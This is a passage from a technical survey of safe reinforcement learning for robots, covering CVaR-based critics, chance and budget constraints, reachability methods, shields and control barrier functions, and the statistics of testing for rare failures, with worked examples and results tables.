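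Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) repeats a short cycle. The robot acts, and the algorithm stores the state, action, reward, cost and next state. It draws a random batch of stored steps and updates the critics. It then calculates the risk of each action as if future cost followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution:

$$\Gamma(s,a) = Q_C(s,a) + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V_C(s,a)}$$

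Here $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard Gaussian. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the fraction is about 1.75, so the risk is the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations. The algorithm changes the policy to favour actions with a high value of $Q_R - \kappa\Gamma$, where $Q_R$ is the expected future return, and adds a bonus for randomness to keep the robot exploring. Finally, it raises the multiplier $\kappa$ if the risk is above the budget and lowers it if the risk is below. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes the second term of $\Gamma$, which leaves an ordinary Lagrangian method.

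At the doorway, the formula gives $10 + 1.755 \times 30$, or about 63, while the true CVaR is 100. A bell curve poorly describes a cost that is usually zero and occasionally large. In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that the Gaussian version may underestimate cost, and add a version with learned quantiles. They report that both versions behaved safely when costs were close to Gaussian, and that the quantile version controlled risk better in complex tasks with non-Gaussian costs.

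Learned quantiles can also be wrong. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes that WCSAC sets its multiplier from the critic's own estimate. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too weak and violations follow. According to Tetteh and Fleming, the paper's method instead updates the multiplier from the measured CVaR of recent episodes.

### When caution stops exploration

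An agent can also fail because its critic overestimates risk. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a small maze with two paths to a goal. The short path has the higher reward and the lower average cost, but a guard occasionally appears and raises the cost far above the limit. The long path has a fixed cost within the limit. An agent that ignores risk takes the short path. When the guard was rare enough, WCSAC took neither path and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to an overestimate of the long path's cost, which cautious exploration did not correct.

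Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC) keeps two reward critics and several quantile cost critics that start from different random weights. Where the critics disagree, the robot probably has little experience. To explore, ORAC adds a multiple of the disagreement to the predicted reward and subtracts a multiple from each predicted cost quantile. It then shifts the robot's action towards those with the best optimistic estimates, but only while the robot collects data.

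ORAC found the long path in the maze, and McCarthy and colleagues report better combinations of reward and cost than WCSAC on two robot tasks and a building-energy simulator. However, the robot carries out the optimistic actions, so this exploration could itself cause accidents on a real machine. As Tetteh and Fleming note, the tail measurements on the robot tasks cover the worst half and the worst quarter of episodes, which are far larger fractions than those at which rare events dominate.

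### Limits on probability and on excess cost

A chance constraint limits how often the robot may go over budget:

$$\Pr(C > d) \le \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, this chance constraint requires the 90% quantile of cost to be at most $d$, so chance constraints and quantile constraints express the same condition. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) gives a general formulation that accepts several definitions of safety, and a distributional critic can estimate the quantities that most of them use.

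At the fork, the 10% limit lets the robot take the fast route one time in ten, for a return of 4.6. The limit would allow the same policy if the fast route had a cost of 5,000 instead of 50, because it counts overruns but, unlike CVaR, ignores their size.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the expected excess of each episode over a budget $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\, C - b)\bigr] \le 0$$

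Hazra and colleagues' penalty averages the costs before comparing them with the budget, which gives zero for the coin toss, whereas Moghimi and Ávila Pires compare each episode's cost with the budget and then average the excesses, which gives 12.5. Read literally, Moghimi and Ávila Pires's constraint forbids any overrun, but their algorithm allows a small tolerance. The excess is also the quantity averaged in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with $\nu$ fixed at $b$, so an average excess of $\epsilon$ guarantees a CVaR of at most $b + \epsilon/\alpha$.

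The policy receives the cost so far, measured against the budget, as part of its state. Each training episode starts with a random budget between 0 and 30, so one policy learns to work with a range of budgets and the designer can change the budget after training. The table gives results for CarGoal1, a task in which a simulated car has to reach goals among hazards, with a budget of 25 and 1,000 test episodes for each of five training runs.

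| What training limits | Budgets in training | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess over budget | Random | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Excess over budget | 25 only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Mean cost | Random | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Mean cost | 25 only | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |

The policies trained on excess had somewhat lower returns, but they exceeded the budget much less often and by smaller amounts. The last two columns also give bounds on the CVaR, the average over the worst tenth of episodes. For the main method, in the top row, it is between 29.5 and 31, slightly too high for the policy to be tail-safe. The version trained only for a budget of 25 has a CVaR of at most 25.6. Both policies trained on mean cost have a CVaR of at least 46.

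### Carrying the budget through the episode

Sauté RL also puts the remaining budget into the state, but its goal is to keep every episode within budget with probability 1. The budget left at step $t$ is $z_t$, which starts at $d$ and changes by the rule

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of the step and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for cost. Costs are never negative, so once an episode has gone over budget it stays over. The single condition on the total is therefore equivalent to requiring $z_t \ge 0$ at every step. Sauté RL enforces that by replacing the reward with an infinite penalty whenever $z_t$ is negative. No separate constraint remains, so the designer can put this change around an existing simulator and train with any ordinary algorithm.

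A computer cannot train on infinite penalties. An infinite penalty would also give every policy the same score if all of them had some small chance of going over budget. In practice the penalty is a large finite number, and Sootla and colleagues prove that the solution's value approaches that of the infinite-penalty problem as the number grows. But with any fixed penalty, a policy that sometimes goes over budget can still score best if it does so rarely enough. If a shortcut adds 2 to the return and goes over budget once in 1,000 episodes, and the total penalty for going over is 1,000, the expected penalty is only 1 and the robot takes the shortcut.

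Dividing by $\gamma_c$ inflates the leftover budget over time. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, one unit left at the start grows to about 150 after 500 steps. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tried a version of their method with this kind of discounting and found that it did much worse than one with a plain running total.

### Whether a violation can still be avoided

A budget counts harm that has already happened. A robot moving at full speed towards a wall one metre away, with a stopping distance of two metres, has done no harm yet but can no longer avoid a collision. Reachability methods learn to recognise such states, which are called infeasible because no policy can stay safe from there onwards. A state is feasible if at least one policy can.

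*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends this idea to random environments, where few states are perfectly safe. Its algorithm, RESPO, trains a network to estimate $\phi^*(s)$, the probability of reaching the infeasible set from state $s$ under the safest policy. The robot maximises its return while staying safe in feasible states, but in infeasible states it ignores the return and follows the safest behaviour available, which may bring it back to a feasible state.

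*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports a proof that RESPO converges to a locally optimal policy if the reachability network learns more slowly than the policy. The multiplier that enforces safety is finite, which limits the result. RESPO's tests included tasks with moving obstacles and a simulation of several drones flying through a tunnel.

Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object that RESPO still combines performance and safety in one weighted objective. They instead use one controller to pursue performance and an emergency controller to maximise the long-run chance of staying in the safe states, assuming the first controller makes the worst choices. Over $n$ steps that chance shrinks roughly like $\Lambda^n$, where $\Lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the table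 of transition probabilities between safe states. Raising $\Lambda$ from 0.999 to 0.9999 increases the chance of staying in them for 1,000 steps from about 37% to about 90%. Lin and colleagues prove convergence for a finite list of states, and their robot test used a single fixed layout.

### Comparing new episodes with a safe reference

The tail of a cost distribution is hard to estimate during training because bad episodes are rare and the policy keeps changing. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the costs of recent episodes are from a distribution that the designer has specified as acceptable, so it doesn't need to fit the tail.

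SteinGate first divides each episode cost by the budget and caps the result at 1. The reference distribution specifies a share of episodes at exactly 0, a share at 1 (the violations), and a smooth curve in between. The measured discrepancy grows if there are too few free episodes, too many violations, or a mismatch in the middle. For the middle part SteinGate uses the kernelised Stein discrepancy, which compares a sample with a known curve without having to estimate the curve that produced the sample. It then computes

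$$U = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[h(C)] + \lambda \times \text{discrepancy}$$

where $h$ is a function that gives high costs extra weight. If $U$ is below a limit, the next update, which uses CPO's trust-region step, improves the reward. Otherwise the update only reduces cost. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$ affects when the algorithm switches and never mixes the two goals. Chemingui and colleagues prove that an update keeps the risk within its limit with high probability if $\lambda$ is large enough relative to the change in the policy.

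They trained each method for 10 million steps with six random seeds. For the last fifth of training, the table gives the share of episodes that stayed within a budget of 25 and the average return of those episodes. In PointGoal1, a simple robot has to reach a goal. EVO fits the tail with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about rare large values. Simmer is a variant of Sauté RL that gradually changes the budget during training.

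| Method | PointGoal1: within budget | PointGoal1: return | CarGoal1: within budget | CarGoal1: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.8% | 19.2 | 25.7% | 22.9 |
| Sauté RL | 56.3% | 14.3 | 57.5% | 17.5 |
| Simmer | 85.8% | 12.3 | 69.8% | 15.6 |
| EVO | 98.8% | 3.7 | 99.7% | 3.2 |
| SteinGate | 98.7% | 9.8 | 99.8% | 12.7 |

SteinGate was about as reliable as EVO and had a much higher return. Sauté RL, which aims to stay within budget with probability 1, went over budget in more than 40% of episodes on these tasks. On two easier tasks that involve driving in circles, it stayed within budget more than 99% of the time. These episodes come from training, when the robot is still exploring, so the finished policies may do better.

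Because of the cap at 1, SteinGate treats an episode with a cost of 26 the same as one with a cost of 1,000. On PointGoal1, it kept 98.7% of episodes within budget. About 13 in every 1,000 therefore went over, and the percentage doesn't show by how much.

### Predicted risk and measured risk

CVaR often refers to different quantities in training and testing. WCSAC's critic predicts the discounted cost still to come from a given state and action, while a tester totals the undiscounted cost of each complete episode and averages the worst totals. Tetteh and Fleming warn that these quantities are related but not interchangeable.

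The discounted version can be stricter. A cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted total of about 2.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so a designer might set the training budget to 2.5. A robot about to spend three steps in a hazard would then exceed the budget, even if the episode's total undiscounted cost is only 3.

A policy can also satisfy the limit from every starting state and exceed it overall, even without discounting. Suppose every episode costs 25 in half of the layouts, while in the other half one episode in 100 costs 250 and the rest cost nothing. Each half has a CVaR at level 0.1 of exactly 25. In 1,000 episodes drawn equally from both, the worst 100 consist of five that cost 250 and 95 that cost 25, for an average of about 36.

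For these reasons, and because the critic may be wrong, low predicted risk during training is weak evidence that the finished policy is safe. When Tetteh and Fleming measured complete episodes on navigation tasks, several of these types of methods failed to keep the worst episodes within the safety limit.

### A catastrophe that passes both tests

A constraint on the tail can allow a rare disaster even when the tail is measured perfectly. The policy that gets stuck among hazards in one layout out of 1,000, at a cost of 1,000, has a mean cost of only 1 and a CVaR at level 0.1 of 10. Both are below a budget of 25, and the policy also satisfies a chance constraint that allows 10% of episodes to go over budget.

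Lowering the level to 0.01 raises the same policy's CVaR to 100, so the policy fails. In general, if a catastrophe of cost $M$ has probability $p \le \alpha$ and all other episodes have zero cost, the CVaR is $pM/\alpha$. A policy with a catastrophe of cost 1,000 therefore passes whenever $p$ is at most $0.025\alpha$. A smaller $\alpha$ can rule out policies with rarer catastrophes, but it requires more data because the estimate uses only a fraction $\alpha$ of the episodes.

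| CVaR level | Highest catastrophe rate that passes | Episodes needed to have ten in the tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 400 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 40,000 | 10,000 |

Ten thousand episodes of 1,000 steps each total 10 million steps, as many as Chemingui and colleagues used for an entire training run. The policy changes with every update during training, so old episodes are soon no longer representative of how it behaves.

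The estimate can also be poor with ten episodes in the tail. With 100 test episodes at level 0.1, the catastrophe usually does not occur and the measured CVaR is 0. If it occurs once, the measured CVaR is already 100, so no test of this size can produce the true value of 10.

WCSAC's Gaussian formula would reject this policy at level 0.1, but only because it overestimates the CVaR. The standard deviation is about 32, which gives an estimate of 56 when the true value is 10. At level 0.001 the formula underestimates the CVaR, giving about 107 when the true value is 1,000. Both estimates require the true variance, which the critic cannot learn before the catastrophe has appeared in its data.

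In principle, a constraint on every episode would rule out the policy, since a single overrun violates the constraint. But the algorithms that pursue such constraints still learn from experience. Sauté RL's penalty has no effect on training until the robot goes over budget, and RESPO's network has no examples of a trap the robot has never entered. Chemingui and colleagues tested SteinGate with 8 to 32 episode costs per update, fewer than the roughly 50 in CPO's humanoid batches, so nearly every update would miss a catastrophe this rare.

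## Shields and safety filters: proofs that depend on a model

A robot cannot learn from experience about a hazard it has never encountered, but a designer who knows how the robot moves and where the hazards are can calculate which actions might lead to harm and block them in advance. A safety filter checks each proposed action and blocks or alters the dangerous ones. A shield is a safety filter built from a formal model. Its calculation covers everything that can happen in the model, however unlikely, so designers can find out about a rare accident without waiting for it to happen. The guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the real system.

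### How a shield checks one action

A shield needs a model of how actions change the situation, a set of states from which the robot can always stay safe, and a test to apply to each action. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the position of the goal.

Suppose the robot is in a corridor of cells, numbered by their distance from a hazard in cell 0. It can go forward, wait or go back. Going forward usually takes it one cell closer, but occasionally the wheels slip and it moves two. Waiting and going back always work, except in cell 1, which is on a ramp. Whatever the robot does there, it may slide into the hazard.

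The designer finds the safe set by elimination. The first pass removes cell 0 because it is the hazard, and the next removes cell 1 because every action there might end in cell 0. Cell 2 remains because the robot can wait there without risk, and all the cells beyond it remain too. Another pass removes nothing, so the set is complete.

The robot is now in cell 2, two cells from the hazard, and its policy proposes going forward. According to the model, that leads to cell 1, or to cell 0 if the wheels slip. Neither is in the safe set, so the shield blocks the action. Waiting leads only to cell 2 and going back leads only to cell 3, so the shield allows both. The shield would also block going forward from cell 3, even if the wheels slip only once in a million moves, because a slip would put the robot in cell 1.

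The proof of safety is a short induction. The robot starts in the safe set, every allowed action leads only to states in the set, and each of those states has at least one allowed action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines the test as a function $\varphi(s,a)$ that equals 1 if the shield has verified action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The function may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one. For a robot with continuous motion, the shield therefore overestimates the range of states an action could lead to.

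Computing the safe set can take a great deal of time and memory. Krasowski and colleagues report that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, one of the most general methods, becomes infeasible beyond about four state variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has 100 million points for four variables and $10^{20}$ for ten. Predictive shields avoid storing the whole set by simulating several steps ahead and checking that the system can end up in a small region already known to be safe. Researchers have also tried them for insulin dosing.

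### Control barrier functions

For machines that move continuously, designers often describe the safe set with a control barrier function $h(x)$. This is a safety margin that is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The usual model of the motion is $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the action, $f(x)$ is how the state changes by itself and $g(x)$ determines the effect of the action. As Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, write it, the filter allows an action only if

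$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\bigl(f(x) + g(x)u\bigr) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

The gradient $\nabla h$ describes how the margin changes with each state variable, so the first term is the rate at which the margin changes under action $u$. The function $\alpha$ limits how fast the margin may shrink. It is zero when the margin is zero and increases with the margin, so the robot can use up its margin quickly when it is far from the edge but can't lose any more at the edge.

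If the robot controls its speed directly, the margin $h$ can be its distance from the hazard in metres. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the condition becomes $u \le h$, where $u$ is the speed towards the hazard in metres per second. The robot may approach the hazard at up to 2 m/s from two metres away, but only at up to 0.1 m/s from ten centimetres away.

A heavier robot that controls only its acceleration needs a different margin, because it takes time to stop. If its speed is $v$ and its hardest braking is $b$, its stopping distance is $v^2/2b$, so a suitable margin $h$ is the distance to the hazard minus that. The condition then limits acceleration to $u \le b(h/v - 1)$. Suppose the robot is three metres from the hazard, moving at 2 m/s, and can brake at up to 1 m/s². Its stopping distance is two metres and its margin is one metre, so it must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more. When the margin reaches zero,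 it must brake as hard as it can, which is just enough to stop it in time.

The difficult part is finding a suitable $h$. Krasowski and colleagues note that this is especially hard when obstacles move. Given $h$, finding the allowed action closest to the policy's proposed action is usually a standard optimisation problem that can be solved quickly.

### Masking, replacing and projecting

Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers on methods with hard guarantees during both training and use, and sorted them by how each method deals with unsafe actions. Suppose that in cell 2 the policy goes forward with probability 0.7, waits with probability 0.2 and goes back with probability 0.1.

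Masking removes the blocked action before the policy chooses and scales up the remaining probabilities, so the robot waits with probability 2/3 and goes back with probability 1/3. Replacement lets the policy choose, then swaps a blocked action for a safe one. The substitute can come from a fixed fail-safe controller or be picked at random, in which case the robot waits with probability 0.55 and goes back with probability 0.45. Projection uses the safe action closest to the blocked one. If that action is waiting, the robot waits with probability 0.9.

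These choices affect learning. Projection tends to pick actions at the edge of what is allowed. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often left the robot with few safe actions at the next step. Small numerical errors could also leave the projection without a solution.

They compared the three approaches on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum upright and holding a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) steady in a vertical plane despite random disturbances. They trained five standard algorithms with ten random seeds each. The protected agents never violated the safety limits, while unprotected agents violated them on both tasks during training, even after their learning had converged. The table gives results from 30 test episodes on the quadrotor task for four of the algorithms. Rewards closer to zero are better, and "replacement" here means substituting a random safe action for an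 unsafe one.

| Algorithm | Violation score, unprotected | Reward, unprotected | Reward, replacement | Reward, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | 0.94 | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
| TD3 | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| SAC | 0.96 | −0.88 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| PPO, fixed list of actions | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 |

Protection increased the reward for three of the algorithms, probably because the quadrotor is rewarded for staying near a fixed position, so an agent that leaves the safe region also loses reward. The version of PPO with a fixed list of actions learned to stay safe without protection, and its protected versions did no better, with rewards from −0.11 to −0.44. Protection should reduce reward more when safety and reward conflict. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of an automated car, which arrives sooner if it drives faster but then has more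 trouble avoiding collisions.

Penalizing each intervention by the filter gave the best results on average, probably because the policy then learns to propose safe actions itself. Without the penalty, projection still altered about half of the SAC agent's actions in the final test, so such a policy is safe only while the filter is attached.

The filters allowed no violations in this benchmark, which confirms that they worked as designed. The benchmark did not test their assumptions, because the simulator drew its disturbances from the same bounded set that the filters assumed.

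### When every action carries some risk

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a shield that limits the probability $p$ that a robot ever enters an unsafe state. A shield that forbids all risk could leave the robot with no allowed action on a floor where any move might go wrong.

The shield gives the robot a risk allowance for the whole episode and keeps track of how much is left. A fixed limit on the risk of each action would let the total risk build up. If the robot takes a 4% risk at every step, its chance of an accident within 20 steps is 56%.

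It begins by computing $\beta(s)$, the lowest probability of an accident that any policy can achieve from state $s$. This is 1 in an unsafe state, and elsewhere it satisfies

$$\beta(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\beta(s')$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$. The computer repeats this calculation until the values settle. The usual procedure approaches the answer from below, which would underestimate the risk, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a version that also gives an upper bound.

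When the robot acts, it also chooses an allowance for each state it might reach. The average of these allowances, weighted by probability, cannot exceed its current allowance, and none can be lower than the $\beta$ of its state. Suppose the current allowance is 5%, and a shortcut has a 4% chance of ending in a hazard. The robot can take the shortcut, but if it gets through, its new allowance is at most about 1%, because $0.04 \times 1 + 0.96 \times 0.0104 \approx 0.05$. It can then take a second such shortcut only about one time in four.

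Any ordinary learning algorithm can then train the policy inside the shield. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method with PPO on several grid worlds, a data-streaming task and a version of Pacman with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training and testing. CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO appeared to learn the constraint but failed to optimise the reward on any task.

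In two of the grid worlds, the robot had to get past lava with at most a 1% chance of falling in. Each move had a 4% chance of going in one of the other three directions, chosen at random. A single move from a cell beside the lava could therefore carry a 1.3% chance of falling in, which exceeded the limit. The shielded agent learned much more slowly than an unshielded one, which took the short, risky path.

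This guarantee still permits an accident in one episode out of 100. It also requires accurate probabilities, while the corridor shield only requires a model in which the wheels can slip. If slips were twice as likely as modelled, the first shortcut alone would have an 8% risk, above the 5% limit.

### Exploring from a safe start when the dynamics are unknown

A designer may not know exactly how the robot moves. Krasowski and colleagues describe several methods that handle this by starting from a cautious set of safe states and expanding it as data comes in. For example, suppose the robot's stopping distance on a new floor is between 0.5 and 2 metres. The robot can begin by practising its braking at least 2 metres from every hazard. If the measurements narrow the range to between 0.9 and 1.1 metres, it can safely go closer, where it can learn more.

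Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to whole policies. They model the unknown dynamics $f^*$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both a prediction $\mu_n$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_n$ for every combination of state and action, $z$. After $n$ episodes, each component of the true dynamics satisfies

$$|\mu_n(z) - f^*(z)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(z)$$

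with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $z$ and all $n$ at once. The factor $\beta_n$ (unrelated to the shield's $\beta$) includes a limit $B$ on how far the true dynamics can differ from the designer's initial model. The uncertainty is small where the robot has collected data and large elsewhere.

Learning starts with a policy that stays within the cost budget, with some room to spare, under every version of the dynamics that the initial model allows. As the robot collects data, fewer versions remain plausible and more policies qualify. Checking every plausible version is intractable, so the algorithm samples a finite number and requires the policy to meet a slightly stricter budget under each. Each policy must also gather a minimum amount of information. Vignola and colleagues prefer this requirement to the exploration bonuses that earlier methods add to the reward, including one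 that Wendl and others published in 2026, because the bonuses need careful tuning.

The proof requires enough samples for at least one to be close to the truth. The number needed is

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\bigl(1 - e^{-d_x(B^2/2 + \phi)}\bigr)}$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state variables and $\phi$ grows as the required accuracy increases. For $\delta = 0.05$, $B = 2$ and $\phi = 1$, this is about 1,200 samples with two state variables and about $3 \times 10^{13}$ with ten. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large, and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice, including on a real robot. But with fewer samples, the proof no longer applies.

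"Safe" also has a weaker meaning here than in the corridor. The constraint limits the expected cost of an episode, so the robot that tosses a coin to choose between a zero-cost route and a costly one could still satisfy it.

### A learned escape route

Yun and colleagues try to keep a hard guarantee for machines with more state variables. Their method, PS2-RL, starts with a small region around a steady state in which a simple controller provably keeps the machine safe. It then trains a neural network, the backup policy, to return the machine to this region. The reward is $\beta^N$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, for a return within $N$ steps without a violation, and zero for a failure. Faster returns therefore receive a larger reward.

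Before each action, the computer simulates the backup policy from the current state. If the simulated path stays safe and reaches the region in time, the machine has an escape route. A filter based on the barrier condition then limits actions to a range that preserves an escape route and picks the one closest to the task policy's proposal. Nobody has to prove that the backup network is good. If it is poor, the simulation finds fewer escape routes and the filter becomes more restrictive, but the machine stays safe. The task policy trains with the filter in place, so it learns to work within these limits.

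Both test tasks reward the machine for following a path that leaves the safe region. In the first, a simple vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of its lane's centre, but the path swings out to 2.5 metres. In the second, the path for a quadrotor with ten state variables is a vertical loop whose top is half a metre above the permitted ceiling.

Yun and colleagues trained ten policies per method and tested each policy on 1,000 episodes, or 10,000 per method. The table gives the share of episodes without a violation, the largest violation, and the typical error in following the path (sideways for the vehicle, in position for the quadrotor).

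| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Largest violation | Error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Largest violation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 1.8% | 8.12 m | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 0.62 m | 1.00 m |
| SAC, high penalty | 100% | 0 | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 0.004 m | 1.14 m |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 30.0% | 1.03 m | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.79 m | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 76.94 m | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 2.41 m | 10.62 m |
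| CBF-RL (barrier function) | 100% | 0 | 1.75 m | 100% | 0 | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.67 m | 0.68 m | 100% | 0 | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0 | 0.97 m | 100% | 0 | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0 | 0.53 m | 100% | 0 | 0.59 m |

PS2-RL with a learned backup had no violations and the lowest error of any method that was fully safe on both tasks. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from the trained quadrotor policy, none of its episodes were safe. When they added the filter only after training, every episode was safe, but the errors were 41% to 45% larger than when they trained with it.

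The comparison favours PS2-RL because PS2-RL uses the exact equations of motion, while SAC and CPO learn from experience alone. The simulator follows the same equations without disturbances, and Yun and colleagues have not yet tested the method on hardware.

Two other rows show the difference between a proof and a perfect test score. SAC with a high penalty had no proof but was safe in all 10,000 vehicle episodes, though the same approach failed in about ten of the quadrotor episodes. Model predictive shielding, which Yun and colleagues group with the provably safe methods, violated the limit in about 220 vehicle episodes. A proof about an idealised controller may not hold for one that acts only at fixed intervals. PS2-RL's guarantee covers the moments when the controller acts, and extends to the time between them only if the controller is fast enough.

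### What the guarantee covers

In the rare layout described earlier, where the robot starts in a pocket between hazards, a shield with the hazards on its map keeps the robot out of them the first time it meets this layout, provided that the robot can safely stand still in the pocket. The robot may earn no reward while it stays there.

The same applies to rare disturbances, as long as they are within the bounds of the model. Suppose a draught can push the speed-controlled robot towards the hazard at up to 0.2 m/s. The filter changes the speed limit from $h$ to $h - 0.2$, so at the edge of the hazard the robot has to back away at 0.2 m/s. This works whether such a draught occurs every day or once a century. But in a draught of 0.5 m/s, the robot still backs away from the edge at only 0.2 m/s, so it is pushed into the hazard at 0.3 m/s.

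The guarantee also fails if the hazard is missing from the model. A shield for stationary hazards does not protect a person who walks into the robot's path, and a shield that treats only the marked circles as unsafe lets the robot break every vase on the floor. Even with a correct model, faulty sensors can make the shield fail, because it checks the measured state. Krasowski and colleagues add that designers often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count unavoidable collisions caused by others. A system that meets this definition can still be involved in serious accidents.

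Defenders of shields can reply that these assumptions can be checked. An engineer can measure draughts for a year without running the policy, and the measurements remain useful after the policy is retrained. Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways to check a model. Conformance checking compares the model with recordings of the real system and widens the model's bounds until they include everything in the recordings. Alternatively, a monitor can compare each new movement with the model's predictions while the robot is in use, as in work by Nathan Fulton and André Platzer. Their later version starts with several candidate models and requires only that at least one of them is always correct.

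This is an advantage over a neural network, which could fail anywhere. But the recordings are a sample and may not contain a rare draught. A monitor can detect a draught only after the robot has started to move with it. If the robot is ten centimetres from the hazard and moving at the filter's limit when the 0.5 m/s draught arrives, the monitor has less than 0.3 seconds to detect it and trigger a faster retreat.

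## How much data rare failures require in training and in testing

Without a trustworthy model of the robot and its surroundings, evidence for its safety has to come from episodes. A tester needs enough episodes to see a rare failure at least once. A learning algorithm needs enough examples of the failure to learn what leads to it, and these become harder to collect as the robot improves.

### What a clean test record shows

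Suppose a robot completes $n$ independent test episodes without a failure. A failure here can be any event the tester decides to count, such as an episode that goes over budget. If the true probability of failure is $p$ per episode, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The tester can rule out every value of $p$ that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

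$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The 95% confidence means that the method gives too low a limit at most one time in 20, not that this particular robot has a 95% chance of being safe.

| Clean episodes | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure |
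|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | over 99.99% | 63.2% |

A test of 100 episodes will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 episodes, and it takes about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$ when none of $n$ test episodes fails, and it rises to about $4.7/n$ when one does.

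The formula also shows that a short test proves little about the mean. If an episode can cost up to 1,000, then after 100 episodes with no cost, the 95% upper confidence bound on the mean cost is still 29.5, which is over a budget of 25. Without further assumptions about the costs, it takes 119 cost-free episodes to show with 95% confidence that the mean is within budget, and 1,197 to show the same for the CVaR at level 0.1.

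These figures assume that the policy stays the same and that the episodes are independent draws. If both the policy and the simulator are deterministic, 1,000 runs from the same starting position are identical and count as one episode. Retraining the robot produces a new policy, so the count restarts from zero. Testers can reduce the number of episodes needed by testing likely failures more often and correcting the estimated failure rate to account for this. Fatal road crashes are very rare per mile, so by the same arithmetic, testing road vehicles takes an enormous number of miles.

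### Training seeds and test episodes

Researchers usually train an algorithm several times with different random seeds. The seed determines the network's initial weights and the robot's random choices while it explores, so each seed produces a different policy. Running more episodes with one policy gives a better estimate of that policy's failure rate, but it doesn't show how often a policy from another training run would fail.

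For example, suppose an algorithm has a 90% chance of producing a flawless policy and a 10% chance of producing one that fails in 10% of episodes. With five seeds, the chance of getting only flawless policies is $0.9^5$, or 59%. In that case, even a million test episodes per policy would not reveal the problem. By the zero-failure formula, five good seeds rule out only rates of bad training runs above 45%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 good seeds.

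With $m$ seeds and $n$ test episodes for each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{mn}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance between the policies' true averages and $\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}$ is the typical variance between episodes of the same policy. More episodes shrink only the second term.

Someone comparing algorithms needs many seeds, while someone about to deploy a particular robot needs many episodes with that robot's policy and learns little from other seeds. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) averages each score over three seeds, three cost limits and 20 test episodes per combination, or 180 episodes in all. If all 180 were without failures, the upper limit on the average failure rate across the nine combinations would be 1.7%, but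 the limit for any one combination, with its 20 episodes, would be 13.9%.

### Making rare events common in a simulator

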